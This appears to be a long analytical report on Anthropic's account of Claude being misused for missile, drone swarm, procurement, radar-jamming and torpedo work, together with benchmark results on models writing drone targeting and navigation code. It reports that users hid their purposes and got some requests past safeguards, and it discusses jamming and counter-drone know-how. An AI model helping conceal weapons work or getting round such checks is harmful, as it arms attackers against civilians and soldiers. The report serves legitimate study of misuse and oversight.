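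In four of the six cases, users worked directly on weapons: missiles in Yemen, a drone swarm in Russia, and torpedo defence and radar jamming in China. In the other two, a Russian buyer looked for goods and a Chinese analyst collected information about microwave weapons. The users worked with Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no weapons work on its newer and more powerful Fable and Mythos models. The cases may therefore understate how much the best models of late 2026 could help the same people if the safeguards let their requests through.

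Anthropic chose the cases because they were the "most notable and novel" it had found, so they can't be used to estimate how common such use is.

### Anthropic as a witness

Governments, United Nations panels and independent investigators have usually been the ones to uncover weapons programmes, often by taking apart hardware already built or fired. A model developer can see a programme much earlier, while the users are still writing the software, but it sees only part of the work. Anthropic has a good record of what the users typed and what Claude wrote, and must infer from it what happened in the workshop or on the test range. It acknowledges that it had a limited view of the Yemeni programme as a whole.

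Anthropic is the only direct source for the weapons cases, but outsiders can more easily check some of the hacking cases in the same publication. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft published its own findings on a method that one of the Russian hacking groups used. Other companies can study malware because it ends up on victims' computers, while guidance software stays with its makers until a weapon carrying it is used.

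The National (2026) quoted one sceptic on X, who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, notes that Anthropic published its findings while planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly. Shalev (2026), in *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO*, adds that two days after publication the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly.

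These facts are reasons for caution, but some of them also make the account more believable. Frightening stories about a product can advertise its power and support a chief executive's case for slowing down. But a company about to go public gains little by telling investors that a missile team used its product and that its safeguards let some of the requests through. So the admissions that embarrass Anthropic are probably the most reliable part of the account.

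Other developers have also reported on their users. According to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), Google said in November 2025 that it had seen Russian military hackers use AI to write malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* reports that OpenAI cut off several hacking groups, including one linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard that used AI to write phishing e-mails. These disclosures are about hacking, so they don't help to check Anthropic's report about missiles and drones.

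### A rocket test in northern Yemen

Anthropic traced one group of users, which it calls a cell, to northern Yemen. It does not name the Houthis, as Shalev points out, although the Associated Press wrote of "Houthi-held Yemen". The Houthis are an armed movement that seized the capital, Sana'a, in 2014 and controls the north-west of the country. A missile team could hardly work there without their consent, but the group's link to the Houthis is inferred from its location.

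The cell had three programmes. The first was a guided rocket meant to home in on its target at the end of its flight. The second was a multistage ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km. The third was a family of missiles called R2000, one version of which was to carry a hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its booster and manoeuvres towards the target at more than five times the speed of sound. Only the guided rocket is known to have reached a test firing.

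The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. Claude adapted an open-source autopilot to the rocket's computer, wrote software to estimate the rocket's position and control its flight, tuned the controls and ran a flight simulation. The users ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the first one's code.

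This is the clearest example so far of an AI adviser supplying labour as well as answers. Much of the starting material was public, including the open-source autopilot, but the cell needed people to make it work in a rocket, and Claude did a good part of that work. The copy of Claude used as a reviewer was probably less useful than a second human engineer, because copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors.

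The cell hid the purpose of its work, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The cell fired the guided rocket, and within hours the users asked Claude to help work out why the test had failed.

That return is also the main reason to think the test failed. Users who conceal their aims might lie about their results too, though it's hard to see what they would gain by asking for help with an imaginary failure. Anthropic does not report whether Claude found the cause, whether the software was at fault, or whether the cell fired another rocket. It has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon.

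With a consultant available on demand, the Yemeni cell could begin its diagnosis on the day of the test, whereas Libya's technicians took years to get one centrifuge running. Claude shortened the design work and the analysis, but each further round still needed a new rocket and somewhere to fire it. A correct diagnosis might have saved the cell a round or two, though a confident but wrong one could have wasted a rocket.

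The failure also fits what American weapons designers told MacKenzie about simulations that nobody has checked against real tests. The cell had simulated the rocket's flight, but neither the simulation nor the reviewing copy of Claude prevented the failure. The failed test did, however, give the cell data it could use to improve its simulation.

Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to public and private partners. By then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that works offline, without Claude or the commercial engineering software that such teams normally use. That reduced its dependence on Anthropic, because a banned team keeps the tools and code it has saved. Bans also don't always last. In one of the biology cases that Anthropic describes, the operator regained access within days.

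### Iranian parts and larger claims

Akash Shah argues in GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026) that the cell used AI to make up for a lack of trained software engineers, which has long kept non-state groups away from advanced weapons. He calls it the first publicly documented case on this scale of a non-state group using a commercial coding agent in place of an engineering team to improve the precision and range of ballistic missiles.

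The claim about replacing engineers matches what Anthropic observed, but the claim about precision and range goes further than the evidence. Anthropic did not report that any missile had become more precise, and range depends mainly on the engine, fuel and weight, which better guidance software does little to change. Anthropic also says that the users in its weapons-development cases already had the hardware and expertise in it. The cell seems to have lacked one speciality rather than the ability to build rockets, as China did when it hired Gowadia.

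The Houthis have obtained that hardware largely from Iran. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* draws on more than 800 missile and drone components that investigators documented after seizures at sea in 2024 and 2025, and finds that Iran has continued to supply the group. According to The Jerusalem Post, the parts from one seizure in June 2025 belonged to at least a dozen weapon systems, including ten types of missile, and some of the electronics were less than two years old.

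Combating Terrorism Center's *Looking West* describes supplies and funding independent of Iran as a key objective of the Houthi leadership, whose top priority is its missiles and unmanned vehicles. Guidance software written in Yemen would serve that aim, but it is only one of many things the Houthis need. They still have to bring in parts for the rest by sea and assemble them during a war. Gornall (2026), in *How much firepower do Yemen’s Houthis still possess?*, reports that coalition air strikes have destroyed missile launchers, weapons factories and stores.

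A missile that met the 2,000 km goal would not extend the Houthis' reach by much. In 2024 a Houthi missile flew more than 1,900 km towards Israel before it crashed, according to estimates the Atlantic Council cites, and it closely resembled an Iranian design. The change would be that Yemenis had designed the new missile, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't show how close they were to that goal.

Some commentators have credited AI with much more. The Beijing News' *有点魔幻！胡塞武装用美国AI研发导弹打美国盟友* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the use of American AI against America's allies, says AI agents changed the performance of Houthi missiles overnight. It appeared two days after the Houthis said they had shot down a Saudi F-15 fighter with a surface-to-air missile they had built themselves. But Anthropic did not describe any of the cell's three programmes as an air-defence missile. The commentary also credits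 AI with a long-range missile fired at Israel's main airport, even though it acknowledges that Iran has supplied the missiles for strikes on Israel.

Houthi statements about their own weapons also need to be treated with some caution. Abo Alasrar, an analyst at the Washington Center for Yemeni Studies, says the movement announced "a barrage" of ballistic missiles against Israel in 2026, while the Israeli military confirmed intercepting one.

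Gornall takes a more moderate view, listing AI beside Iranian technology and domestic manufacturing as things that help the Houthis develop better weapons. He may be right, but the evidence for AI's role is weaker than the evidence for Iran's. Investigators have handled hundreds of Iranian parts, whereas the case for AI rests on one company's account of a rocket that apparently failed.

*Военный эксперт допустил, что хуситы могут использовать ИИ для разработки ракет* (Kashevarova, 2026), a report for Russian state media, quotes the Russian air-defence historian Yuri Knutov as saying that he readily believes the Houthis used AI, but that their limited access to American or Chinese models holds them back. Knutov is judging what is plausible and does not claim to have seen the code or the rocket. Limited access to models also seems to have been less of a constraint than the supply of parts,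 since the cell kept working with Claude despite many refusals, but nothing it obtained from a model could replace a shipment of parts.

Trevithick (2026), in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, calls the misuse a sign of what is to come. More such use seems likely. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* observes that terrorist groups usually adopt technology that is already on sale, in wide use or proven by others, and programming agents are now all three. It is harder to predict whether the groups that adopt them will get better weapons, which will depend on what else those groups have.

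### A drone swarm on the workbench

The Russian drone team had an easier hardware problem. It wanted to build a swarm of first-person-view (FPV) drones that would work together and attack without a pilot. FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot normally flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use them in huge numbers as flying bombs.

Anthropic thinks the team was a small group of freelance specialists with ties to a regional university, not part of the Russian state. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic found were used only for ordinary freelance work. The team said it had money from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two state-backed technology programmes, the Advanced Research Foundation and the National Technology Initiative. Anthropic could not verify the claim, and freelancers have a reason to exaggerate their backing.

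The work began in mid-May 2026 and lasted at most three and a half months, since Anthropic's account covers only activity it shut down by the end of August. The team used Claude Code to write and test software for most of the system. One part let the drones share information and keep coordinating when something failed, another steered a drone to its target by camera, and a third was meant to locate the people flying enemy drones. The team also planned to put a small language model on board to choose between attacking, observing and returning home. Under this design, the model could select a target, including a person, and order the detonation with no human involved.

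These tasks span several specialities, and a small team rarely has an expert in each. Claude therefore reduced the need for skilled labour here too, though perhaps in a different way than in Yemen. Shah treats the two cases as unrelated groups that both used AI to compensate for a shortage of specialists, and he sees a hint of a larger pattern. But the Russians were already specialists, and may have used Claude mainly to work faster and cover more ground. Two cases are also weak evidence of a trend, especially since Anthropic picked them for their novelty.

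The team tested its software in simulation, then loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards and connected them to the simulation. Engineers do this to find faults that simulation alone can miss, such as a program that runs too slowly on the actual chip. This was real progress, but Anthropic does not describe any flight, either by a single drone or by several together.

In flight, the drones would have faced wind, damage and radio jamming, which do not arise on a workbench. Target recognition might have been the hardest problem. The team trained its image-recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine, sorted into "enemy" and "friendly", and configured it not to target Russian equipment. But the two armies use some of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and videos posted online are not a representative sample of what a drone's camera sees. Software trained this way could therefore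 do well in a demonstration and still attack the wrong side.

Even so, AI help could matter more in Russia than in Yemen. FPV drones are cheap, so a team can build one, crash it and try again within days. Faster programming therefore shortens each design cycle by a larger share than it does for a rocket team that needs weeks to prepare a firing. AI models also seem to be improving at this kind of work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) finds steady progress in simulated tests on tasks such as engineering a drone to hit a moving target.

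The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) attributes the story to the company. It is unclear how much the team added to Russia's own abilities. The Russian state has its own drone makers and spies. Another case in Anthropic's publication concerns hackers whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage and who used Claude throughout their operations. They stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. For a government that can do this, a freelance team with an AI programmer is one source of drone software among several. The AI probably made a much larger difference to the freelancers' own abilities.

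### Purchasing for Russian state customers

In the second Russian case, someone used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military uses, rather than to design weapons. He said he was a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, an organisation that develops technical equipment. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably in the Russian government and defence industry. The goods included German-made magnetic sensors, several thousand wafers for solar cells of the kind used on spacecraft, oxygen systems for aircrew, and computing and encryption equipment.

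Claude searched for suppliers, drafted price enquiries in three languages, wrote tender specifications and worked out costs. Using browser automation, it also collected prices for about 40 items per tender and kept the spreadsheets in order. These are a procurement clerk's tasks and don't require an engineer, so the time saved was clerical.

The case nonetheless suggests that advice can help somewhat with a shortage of materials. A model can help a buyer find out who sells a magnetic sensor and how to ask for it. In briefings to his director, the buyer acknowledged that European controls blocked direct supply and presented the purchases as a way round them. For a country under sanctions, much of the difficulty of getting a part lies in this kind of paperwork, so making the paperwork easier makes the part a little easier to get.

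The purchases still depended on other people, since a supplier had to agree to sell, somebody had to pay, and customs officers had to let the goods through. The correspondence mentions an order that had supposedly shipped already, but Anthropic does not establish that controlled goods reached a Russian weapons maker. It could not confirm the final customer for some of the orders, and the buyer said the sensors were for civilian biomedical work. His business was mixed, and one of its five strands was a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

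Developers may find this sort of help harder to stop than help with a missile. Anthropic has added classifiers for requests about weapons development and high-yield explosives, but it notes that each of this buyer's requests looked mundane on its own. Thousands of legitimate companies ask for quotations and tender documents every day. Export rules on technical data would not cover much of this help either, because a letter asking the price of a sensor doesn't explain how to build one.

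## Simulated tests of models writing drone flight software

The Yemeni and Russian cases don't show how good the guidance software was, or how much of it the users could have written without Claude. Testing models alone under identical conditions can at least provide evidence about the quality of the software. Anthropic released the results of such a test on the same day as its account of the misuse. Half of the study concerned finding people from their photographs and posts, and the other half measured how well models write flight software for a small drone and improve it from one flight to the next.

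Each model received a written brief, a programming workspace and a simulated drone that had to cope with wind and imperfect sensors. The model wrote the flight code and launched the drone, which then flew on that code alone. Afterwards the model received the outcome, flight path, instrument logs and onboard camera images, as a human engineer would after a test flight. It revised the code and flew again until it had used all its launches, 15 in the payload task and 12 in each of the other two. Conditions varied randomly between launches, so a model could not succeed by memorising one scenario, but every model faced the same variations.

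Four of the five models were Anthropic's Opus 5, Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 places it below the company's Opus and Mythos models. The fifth was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it without the developer's supervision.

### Reaching a vehicle

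In the first task, the drone started in the air with a vehicle in view, and a mark on the first camera image showed the program which vehicle to hit. The code then had to track the vehicle and fly the drone into it. Some Ukrainian FPV drones already work this way, with the pilot choosing the target and onboard software flying the last few hundred metres.

Anthropic built nine settings by changing how the vehicle moved, how much it stood out and what surrounded it. Each model had 60 launches in every setting (five trials of 12), for a total of 540 per model.

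| Share of launches that hit the vehicle | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, highly visible car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Car moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Roadside clutter and a varying speed cut the hit rate of Opus 5's software from 47% to 30%. When the vehicle had a dull colour that blended into the scene, only Opus 5's software hit it at all, in 8% of launches. No model's software could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys.

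The score counts every launch, including the early ones in which a model was still finding its mistakes, so it reflects both how quickly the model learns and how good its final program is. Opus 5's 80% could mean that it usually missed two or three times and then hardly ever again, or that its finished program still missed one time in five. The finished program would be much more useful in the first case.

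The overall rates also depend on the mix of settings, so 20% is not an estimate of how often such a drone would hit something in a war. The parked, highly visible car accounts for about 48 of Opus 5's roughly 108 hits. Sonnet 5 hit a vehicle about four times in 540 launches, and three of those were on that car.

Small gaps between models in these tests could be due to chance. Against the moving car, Mythos Preview had about 12 hits and Mythos 5 about 10, and the 60 launches are not independent attempts because those within one trial share most of their code. The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is far too large to be due to chance.

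### Dropping a payload and flying without GPS

In the second task, the drone had to find a target with its own cameras and release weights onto it. The drone carried three weights on each flight, and a flight succeeded if the median miss was within five metres.

| Share of flights that succeeded | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still, marked target | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all | 83% | 92% |
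| Moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |
| Camouflaged car zigzagging among obstacles | 44% | 53% | 30% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

Every model could do the easiest version, and Kimi K3 was much closer to the leaders than in the vehicle task. Its success rate was about 70% of Opus 5's on the moving payload target, but only 8% over the nine vehicle settings. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a hacking study, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Its distance from the best American models therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, and a single figure for how far open-weight models lag would hide most of that variation.

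The third task was to fly through a series of waypoints when GPS might fail or give false readings. After 12 practice flights, Anthropic scored the finished program on five new ones, which measures the program more cleanly than the vehicle task does.

With accurate GPS, the programs from every model except Sonnet 5, whose program could not reliably fly the route in wind, typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When GPS became unreliable, the programs from Opus 5 and the two Mythos models detected that it disagreed with the drone's other instruments and stopped relying on it. Opus 5's program typically finished 15 to 20 metres from the destination, with about a third of its flights ending within five metres, and the Mythos models' programs finished a little under 30 metres away. The programs from Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 kept relying on the false position and finished well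 over 100 metres away. No model's program succeeded when the GPS position was falsified slowly and subtly, or in the hardest setting.

These results are fairly good news for defenders, though only for now. Armies already use the countermeasures that worked in the simulation, such as camouflage, decoys and gradual interference with GPS. They worked against programs that a model wrote over 12 to 15 flights without help.

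### Why Opus 5 got more from each launch

All five models began the vehicle task with much the same approach but differed in how well they carried it out and revised it. Anthropic found that Opus 5 changed about 9% of its lines of code between launches, compared with 25% for Mythos Preview, which also made about five times as many large restructurings. In most trials, Opus 5 switched early to more advanced steering methods. It also wrote its own small simulation of the drone and tested its code there before using a launch, which none of the other four models tried.

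Small edits make a test flight easier to interpret. If only one part of a program changes and the next flight goes better, that change is probably the reason. When a quarter of the program changes at once, an improvement in one place can hide a new fault in another. Random variation between launches makes the cause even harder to identify, so a model that makes large edits may discard code that was working.

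The private simulation saves launches, the scarcest resource in the experiment. In the design-cycle model, it catches most mistakes with a fast test instead of a slow one and leaves the launches for checking whether the simulation was right. The Yemeni rocket team would gain more from this habit than the Russian drone team. But the flights Opus 5 was simulating were themselves simulated. A short program can reproduce simplified physics much more easily than a real aircraft in real wind, so the habit probably helped more here than it would outdoors.

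Anthropic observed these habits but didn't vary them, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. A model with a good first program needs fewer large changes, so small edits may partly result from success. If a simple instruction could produce the same habits in a weaker model, the gaps in the tables would matter less than they appear to.

Overall ability doesn't explain the ranking very well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as not more capable overall than Fable 5, the company's best generally available model at the time. In the other half of the September study, both Mythos models were far more accurate than Opus 5 at working out where photographs had been taken. Fable 5 was not in the drone comparison, but it showed a similar habit in Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, a test of models programming a surveillance drone. It built a rough copy of the test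 environment to catch errors before submitting its code.

### How models revise rockets, optical chips and other designs

Researchers had already seen a difference between knowing engineering and improving a design. In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) connected four models to a simulator for the large hobby rockets that student teams build. The models chose parts and dimensions, received the simulated results and tried again. A person with several years' experience in student rocket competitions did the same with ten attempts.

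The first task was mainly to reach a set altitude. Claude 3.7, the best of the four models, began with a score of 63, and the human expert began with 44. By the fifth attempt the human had reached 76.6, while Claude 3.7 levelled off at 75.7 even with 30 attempts. In a harder task that rewarded landing close to a chosen point, the human reached 91.6 and the best model 71.8.

These models are long out of date, and the comparison used only one student-level expert, so the result doesn't show that people still revise designs better. It does show that a model can start ahead of a person because of its prior knowledge but finish behind because it learns less from feedback. The models did learn something from feedback, since each scored higher by revising than by submitting ten independent designs and keeping the best.

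Simonds then trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, by rewarding it for designs that scored well. It scored 80.0 on the first task and 95.6 on the second, beating the larger models and the human. It needed about 3,000 simulated flights, while the human had ten attempts. If each simulation took half a day, running 3,000 in a row would take just over four years, so the method suits fields with a fast, trustworthy simulator. In such a field, a specialised open-weight model might do much better than Kimi K3's untrained scores suggest.

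More attempts help less and less. Chi, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier-Eng*, gave models working solutions to 47 engineering problems, such as charging a battery quickly without damaging it, and let them make a fixed number of revisions. They followed one open-weight model through 500 revisions of each. Two rules describe its progress roughly:

chance that revision *t* is an improvement ∝ 1/*t*

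size of the *k*-th improvement ∝ 1/*k*

Under the first rule, the total number of improvements grows with the logarithm of the number of revisions. Going from 10 revisions to 100 therefore brings about as many improvements as going from 100 to 1,000, and the later improvements are smaller. By the same rule, the first 12 revisions bring nearly half as many improvements as 500 would. The typical problem had only seven improvements in the whole run.

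This suggests that a limit of a dozen launches is less restrictive than it sounds, at least for a model that already has a working program. It applies less well to the hardest drone settings, where the models never had a working program to improve and another launch might have led to one.

Chi and colleagues also compared one series of 256 revisions with several shorter series that added up to the same total. Splitting the work into two or four series lowered the score by about 1%, while splitting it into 16 lowered it by 9%. An adversary with limited testing would therefore do better to let one or a few agents keep learning from their own failures than to have many start from scratch.

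Frontier models looked less capable in the most recent of these benchmarks than in the drone tests. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, November 2026) set agents 26 tasks in physics-based engineering, many of which involved devices that guide or process light on a chip. The agents used specialist software and had a limited number of simulator tests. GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each met the performance targets in five tasks (19.2%), and no other configuration did better.

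Most of the leading models' failures were designs that followed the rules but performed too poorly. GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design in all 16 open-ended tasks, although the simulator reported faults in 148 of its tests before it got there. Only two of those designs met their targets. The model was good at removing errors but much worse at finding a design worth refining, a skill that saves a hardware team whole design cycles. In one case, a weaker model, GLM 5.3 Flash, spotted an error and worked out the correction but kept using the old version.

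Momeni and colleagues also gave GLM 5.3 Flash four hours instead of two, and 60 tests instead of 40. It then produced valid designs for six of the 16 tasks, up from three but still fewer than half.

The specialists who built the open-ended tasks checked that a valid design existed, but not that anyone could meet every performance target in two hours, so the 19.2% pass rate does not show that human engineers would have done better in the same time. *SimuVerity* (2026) also found weaknesses outside optics. It tested six agents on 101 tasks across ten branches of engineering, which required them to build working simulation models from written specifications. The agents could not do this effectively across the branches.

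### From the simulator to a real drone

Anthropic calls its drone results "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models had no internet access, no library of complete solutions and no human partner to study the flight data, while a real user could have all three. Anthropic adds that a person could help correct many of the weaker models' mistakes. Some drones already in service also carry a separate component that tracks the target, which would prevent the failure that caused most of the misses in the harder settings.

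This is convincing for scores in the simulator, where such help could hardly make the results worse. It is less convincing for real drones, because moving from simulation to hardware can lower performance as well as raise it. The simulated scenery was far simpler than a real landscape, which made the vehicle easier to recognise. But camouflage was also easier to achieve in the simulation, and real drones can carry better cameras. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which of these effects is larger.

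Anthropic acknowledges that nothing replaces hardware testing. It says it relies on its misuse cases to show that the threat is real, and on the simulations to show how models' abilities are changing. But neither the Yemeni nor the Russian team is known to have produced a working weapon, so their cases can't substitute for hardware tests.

*Project Pilot* includes a real drone. Andon Labs, which ran the tests, split the task of finding and following a person in an office into five steps: mapping the space, working out the drone's position, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. Its staff wrote a reference program for each step with help from coding agents. The 15 models also wrote programs instead of steering the drone move by move. In the forum discussion of *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, the benchmark's developers said that direct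 steering made the drone too slow to follow anyone and that models were very bad at it.

In simulation, Fable 5 matched or beat the reference in four of the five steps at its best, but in only three when averaged over ten runs. Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that models can do a task reliably about six months after they can first do it once. On the real drone, Fable 5's program recognised and followed a person better than the reference did. It could not fly between rooms because errors in its map carried over into the later steps, and it flew at a wall that it had misidentified as a doorway.

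Because of errors like these, scores on separate tasks are a poor guide to success on a whole mission. If a job has five steps and each works 80% of the time independently, the whole job works only 33% of the time. The September study also scored its three tasks separately, although a real attack might need a drone to get through GPS interference and then find a moving vehicle. Improving a weak step can also raise the success rate of the whole job, and Anthropic and Andon Labs expect the complete job to come within reach quickly once a model can build the map.

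Code written by a model can fly a real drone on easier tasks. In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had AI write all the code for a command station that ran on board a drone and planned and carried out its missions, and showed it working in flight. Planning a route and displaying flight data are much easier than hitting an evasive vehicle, but by 2025 writing the software for them no longer required a human programmer.

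None of these benchmarks compared people who had a model with people who did not, so they don't show how much a model would help an adversary. Holder, an aerospace engineer, built a separate test that is also called *DroneBench*. He gave models four tasks in drone control, most of which had taken him an hour or two. Claude's success rate rose from 20% to 60% in three months, which he found alarming. But he doubts that such help is the main danger. He argues that the field is "not that hard", since the necessary knowledge fits into a few hundred lines of well-documented code, and that a determined person could have managed it in 2022.

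Holder is probably right about basic flight control, but less clearly right about the harder settings in the September study, where Opus 5 also failed. He suspects that models are weaker at drone control than at ordinary programming because so much of the best code is in defence companies' export-controlled files, which models cannot train on. If so, export controls have unintentionally held the models back a little. Neither his tasks nor Anthropic's required anyone to obtain a motor, build an airframe or make an explosive, and Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

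## Radar jamming, torpedo defence and microwave weapons in China

The three Chinese cases in Anthropic's September 2026 publication concern radar jamming, torpedo defence and microwave weapons. In all three, Claude produced software or documents, and Anthropic reports no finished hardware. The value of that help depends partly on how much work it takes to turn a good document into a working system. Radar takes a great deal, because the software is of no use without expensive hardware, whereas a small drone can fly well on cheap parts.

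### From a specification to a working radar

A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. The delay before an echo returns shows the object's distance, and a shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. A radar's specification usually states how far away it must detect a target of a given size, how accurately it must measure position and speed, how much sky it must cover and how well it must resist jamming. It also sets limits on weight, electrical power and cost.

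These requirements conflict with one another. The signal spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so:

strength of the echo ∝ 1/distance⁴

If everything else stays the same, doubling a radar's range takes 16 times the transmitted power. An engineer can double the range in a specification in a few seconds, but building the radar may then require new amplifiers, a larger antenna, more cooling and a bigger vehicle.

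Radar components are difficult to design because a powerful transmitter sits beside a receiver that has to pick up an extremely faint echo. Many modern radars steer the beam by adjusting the timing of the signal at each of the antenna's hundreds or thousands of small elements. Signal processing has to separate the target from echoes off the ground, the sea, rain and birds. A radar that checks a million points a second and wrongly reports a target at one in a million still raises a false alarm every second on average.

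Assembling the parts creates faults that none of them had alone. Neighbouring antenna elements disturb each other, amplifiers overheat, and other equipment on the ship or vehicle interferes. Small differences between elements also distort the beam, so engineers calibrate the radar by measuring each element and correcting for its errors. The right corrections change as the equipment warms up and ages. Finally, the team has to fly real aircraft past the radar, because an aircraft's echo varies greatly with its angle to the radar.

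### Software for planning attacks on air defences

One user in China avoided most of these difficulties by modelling other people's radars instead of building one. The user was writing software for electronic warfare, the use of radio waves to detect, jam or deceive an opponent's radar and communications. Textbooks cover the basic physics of jamming. A jammer's signal travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of the distance, while the radar's echo weakens with the fourth power. A fairly weak jammer can therefore hide a distant aircraft, but the echo overpowers the jamming once the aircraft is close enough.

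The software had about 16 modules, and the user built 12 versions of it with Claude's chat, coding and agent tools. According to Anthropic, Claude worked on everything from the physics of detection and jamming to the user interface. The software analysed an opponent's radars, missile sites, command posts and communications centres. It calculated what the radars could detect and how well jamming would work, ranked the targets by value and vulnerability, and allocated jamming flights to them over a campaign of several days.

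Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, major air bases and batteries of American Patriot and Taiwanese Tien Kung air-defence missiles. This shows that the user had a war over Taiwan in mind. It is weaker evidence of an actual plan of attack, because Taiwan is the obvious example for a Chinese military researcher to choose.

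Anthropic thinks the user was a defence researcher. Account data and flagged content pointed to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Such a person probably understood jamming already but lacked available programmers. Claude could do the work of a small software team without the user needing to have one assigned.

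The software's predictions could only be as accurate as its figures for each radar's power, antenna and methods of resisting jamming, and armies keep the most important of these secret. Anthropic does not report where the user's figures came from or whether anyone compared the predictions with measurements. A planning tool also needs new figures whenever the other side changes its defences, although updating a finished program is much easier than writing one. For example, Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026*, reported that Taiwan's state weapons developer had revealed details of a hypersonic missile interceptor that could be central to a proposed new air-defence system.

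The user also ran a separate AI model on an internal network and connected the software to it, so the ban on the user's Claude accounts probably did not stop the software from working. An internal model would also let the institution add secret data that it would never send to an American company, so Claude may have helped build a tool that its owners could improve in private.

### A torpedo defence proposal and its hostile reviewer

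Another user wanted to sell a system for intercepting torpedoes. Claude drafted a Chinese-language specification for its fire control, the part that aims the defensive weapon and decides when to launch it. The user hoped a Chinese defence manufacturer would approve the document, after which the project could move to certification and operational testing. Claude also wrote a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, prepared a slide presentation for executives, and compared the system with American programmes using public information.

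The user claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the US defence industry. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a Chinese manufacturer that hoped to supply the PLA's navy, but it could not identify a particular company or person.

After each draft of the proposal, the user told Claude to criticise it as a hostile expert, then used the criticism to write the next version. In the design-cycle model, a review is the test that a document has to pass. An AI model can read 200 pages in minutes, while human experts may take weeks. Claude therefore shortened both the drafting and the review.

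But a proposal can become more convincing without the weapon becoming better. A hostile reviewer is good at finding gaps, contradictions and unsupported claims, and fixing them makes officials more likely to approve the project. The reviewer can't discover how the system will perform in the sea, where it has to pick out a torpedo's sound from the noise of waves, other ships and the ship it is protecting. A persuasive proposal could even harm the buyer by winning money for a bad design.

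Claude also built parts of the fire-control software and drew up a table of tests for them. Anthropic concludes that the user shortened the work on certification records, compliance documents and the fire-control logic. Certification and compliance paperwork can take up much of an engineer's time in a large defence bureaucracy, so the time saved may be greater than it appears. How much sooner the navy would get a working system, if it ever gets one, depends mainly on building it and testing it at sea.

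### Public information on microwave weapons

In the remaining Chinese case, a person used Claude to study foreign directed-energy weapons, not to design any. The person claimed to edit an internal defence intelligence publication and lead a team of three. The team was especially interested in high-power microwave weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of radio energy and can in principle stop many drones at once. One such weapon was vehicle-mounted, and its existence had become public only days earlier.

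Over dozens of sessions, the team tried to work out which microwave-generating device the weapon used and which company supplied it. Claude helped assign probabilities to the candidates and revise them as new information came in, and it traced the reported ownership of suppliers. The team wanted to reverse-engineer the weapon, find countermeasures and compare it with Chinese systems. It drafted requests for the release of documents from a foreign military programme office and produced a 23-page report on another country's microwave programmes. Its briefings were for senior Communist Party, military or state security leaders.

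This is ordinary intelligence work, and Anthropic considered it highly professional. The team used more than a dozen databases, ranked its sources by credibility and attached appendices of about 45 pages to its briefings. Three people with Claude could probably cover as much material as a much larger office without it. Anthropic does not report whether they identified the right device, and a model that assigns probabilities to guesses can make a weak conclusion look more precise than it is.

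A correct answer would show Chinese engineers which approach had worked for somebody else, even if it didn't explain how to make the device. They could then pursue fewer alternatives, as the Soviet bomb team did with Klaus Fuchs's description. Spies and hackers would also learn which company to target. Export controls offer little protection here, because the team was collecting information that was already public, and the sensitive part was the conclusion it hoped to draw.

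### Whether China needed the help

None of the three users appears to have obtained anything from Claude that they could not have obtained otherwise. They worked in or near a rich defence industry and used Claude mainly to save time and labour. One could reasonably conclude that the cases hardly matter, since such institutions would have finished the same work anyway.

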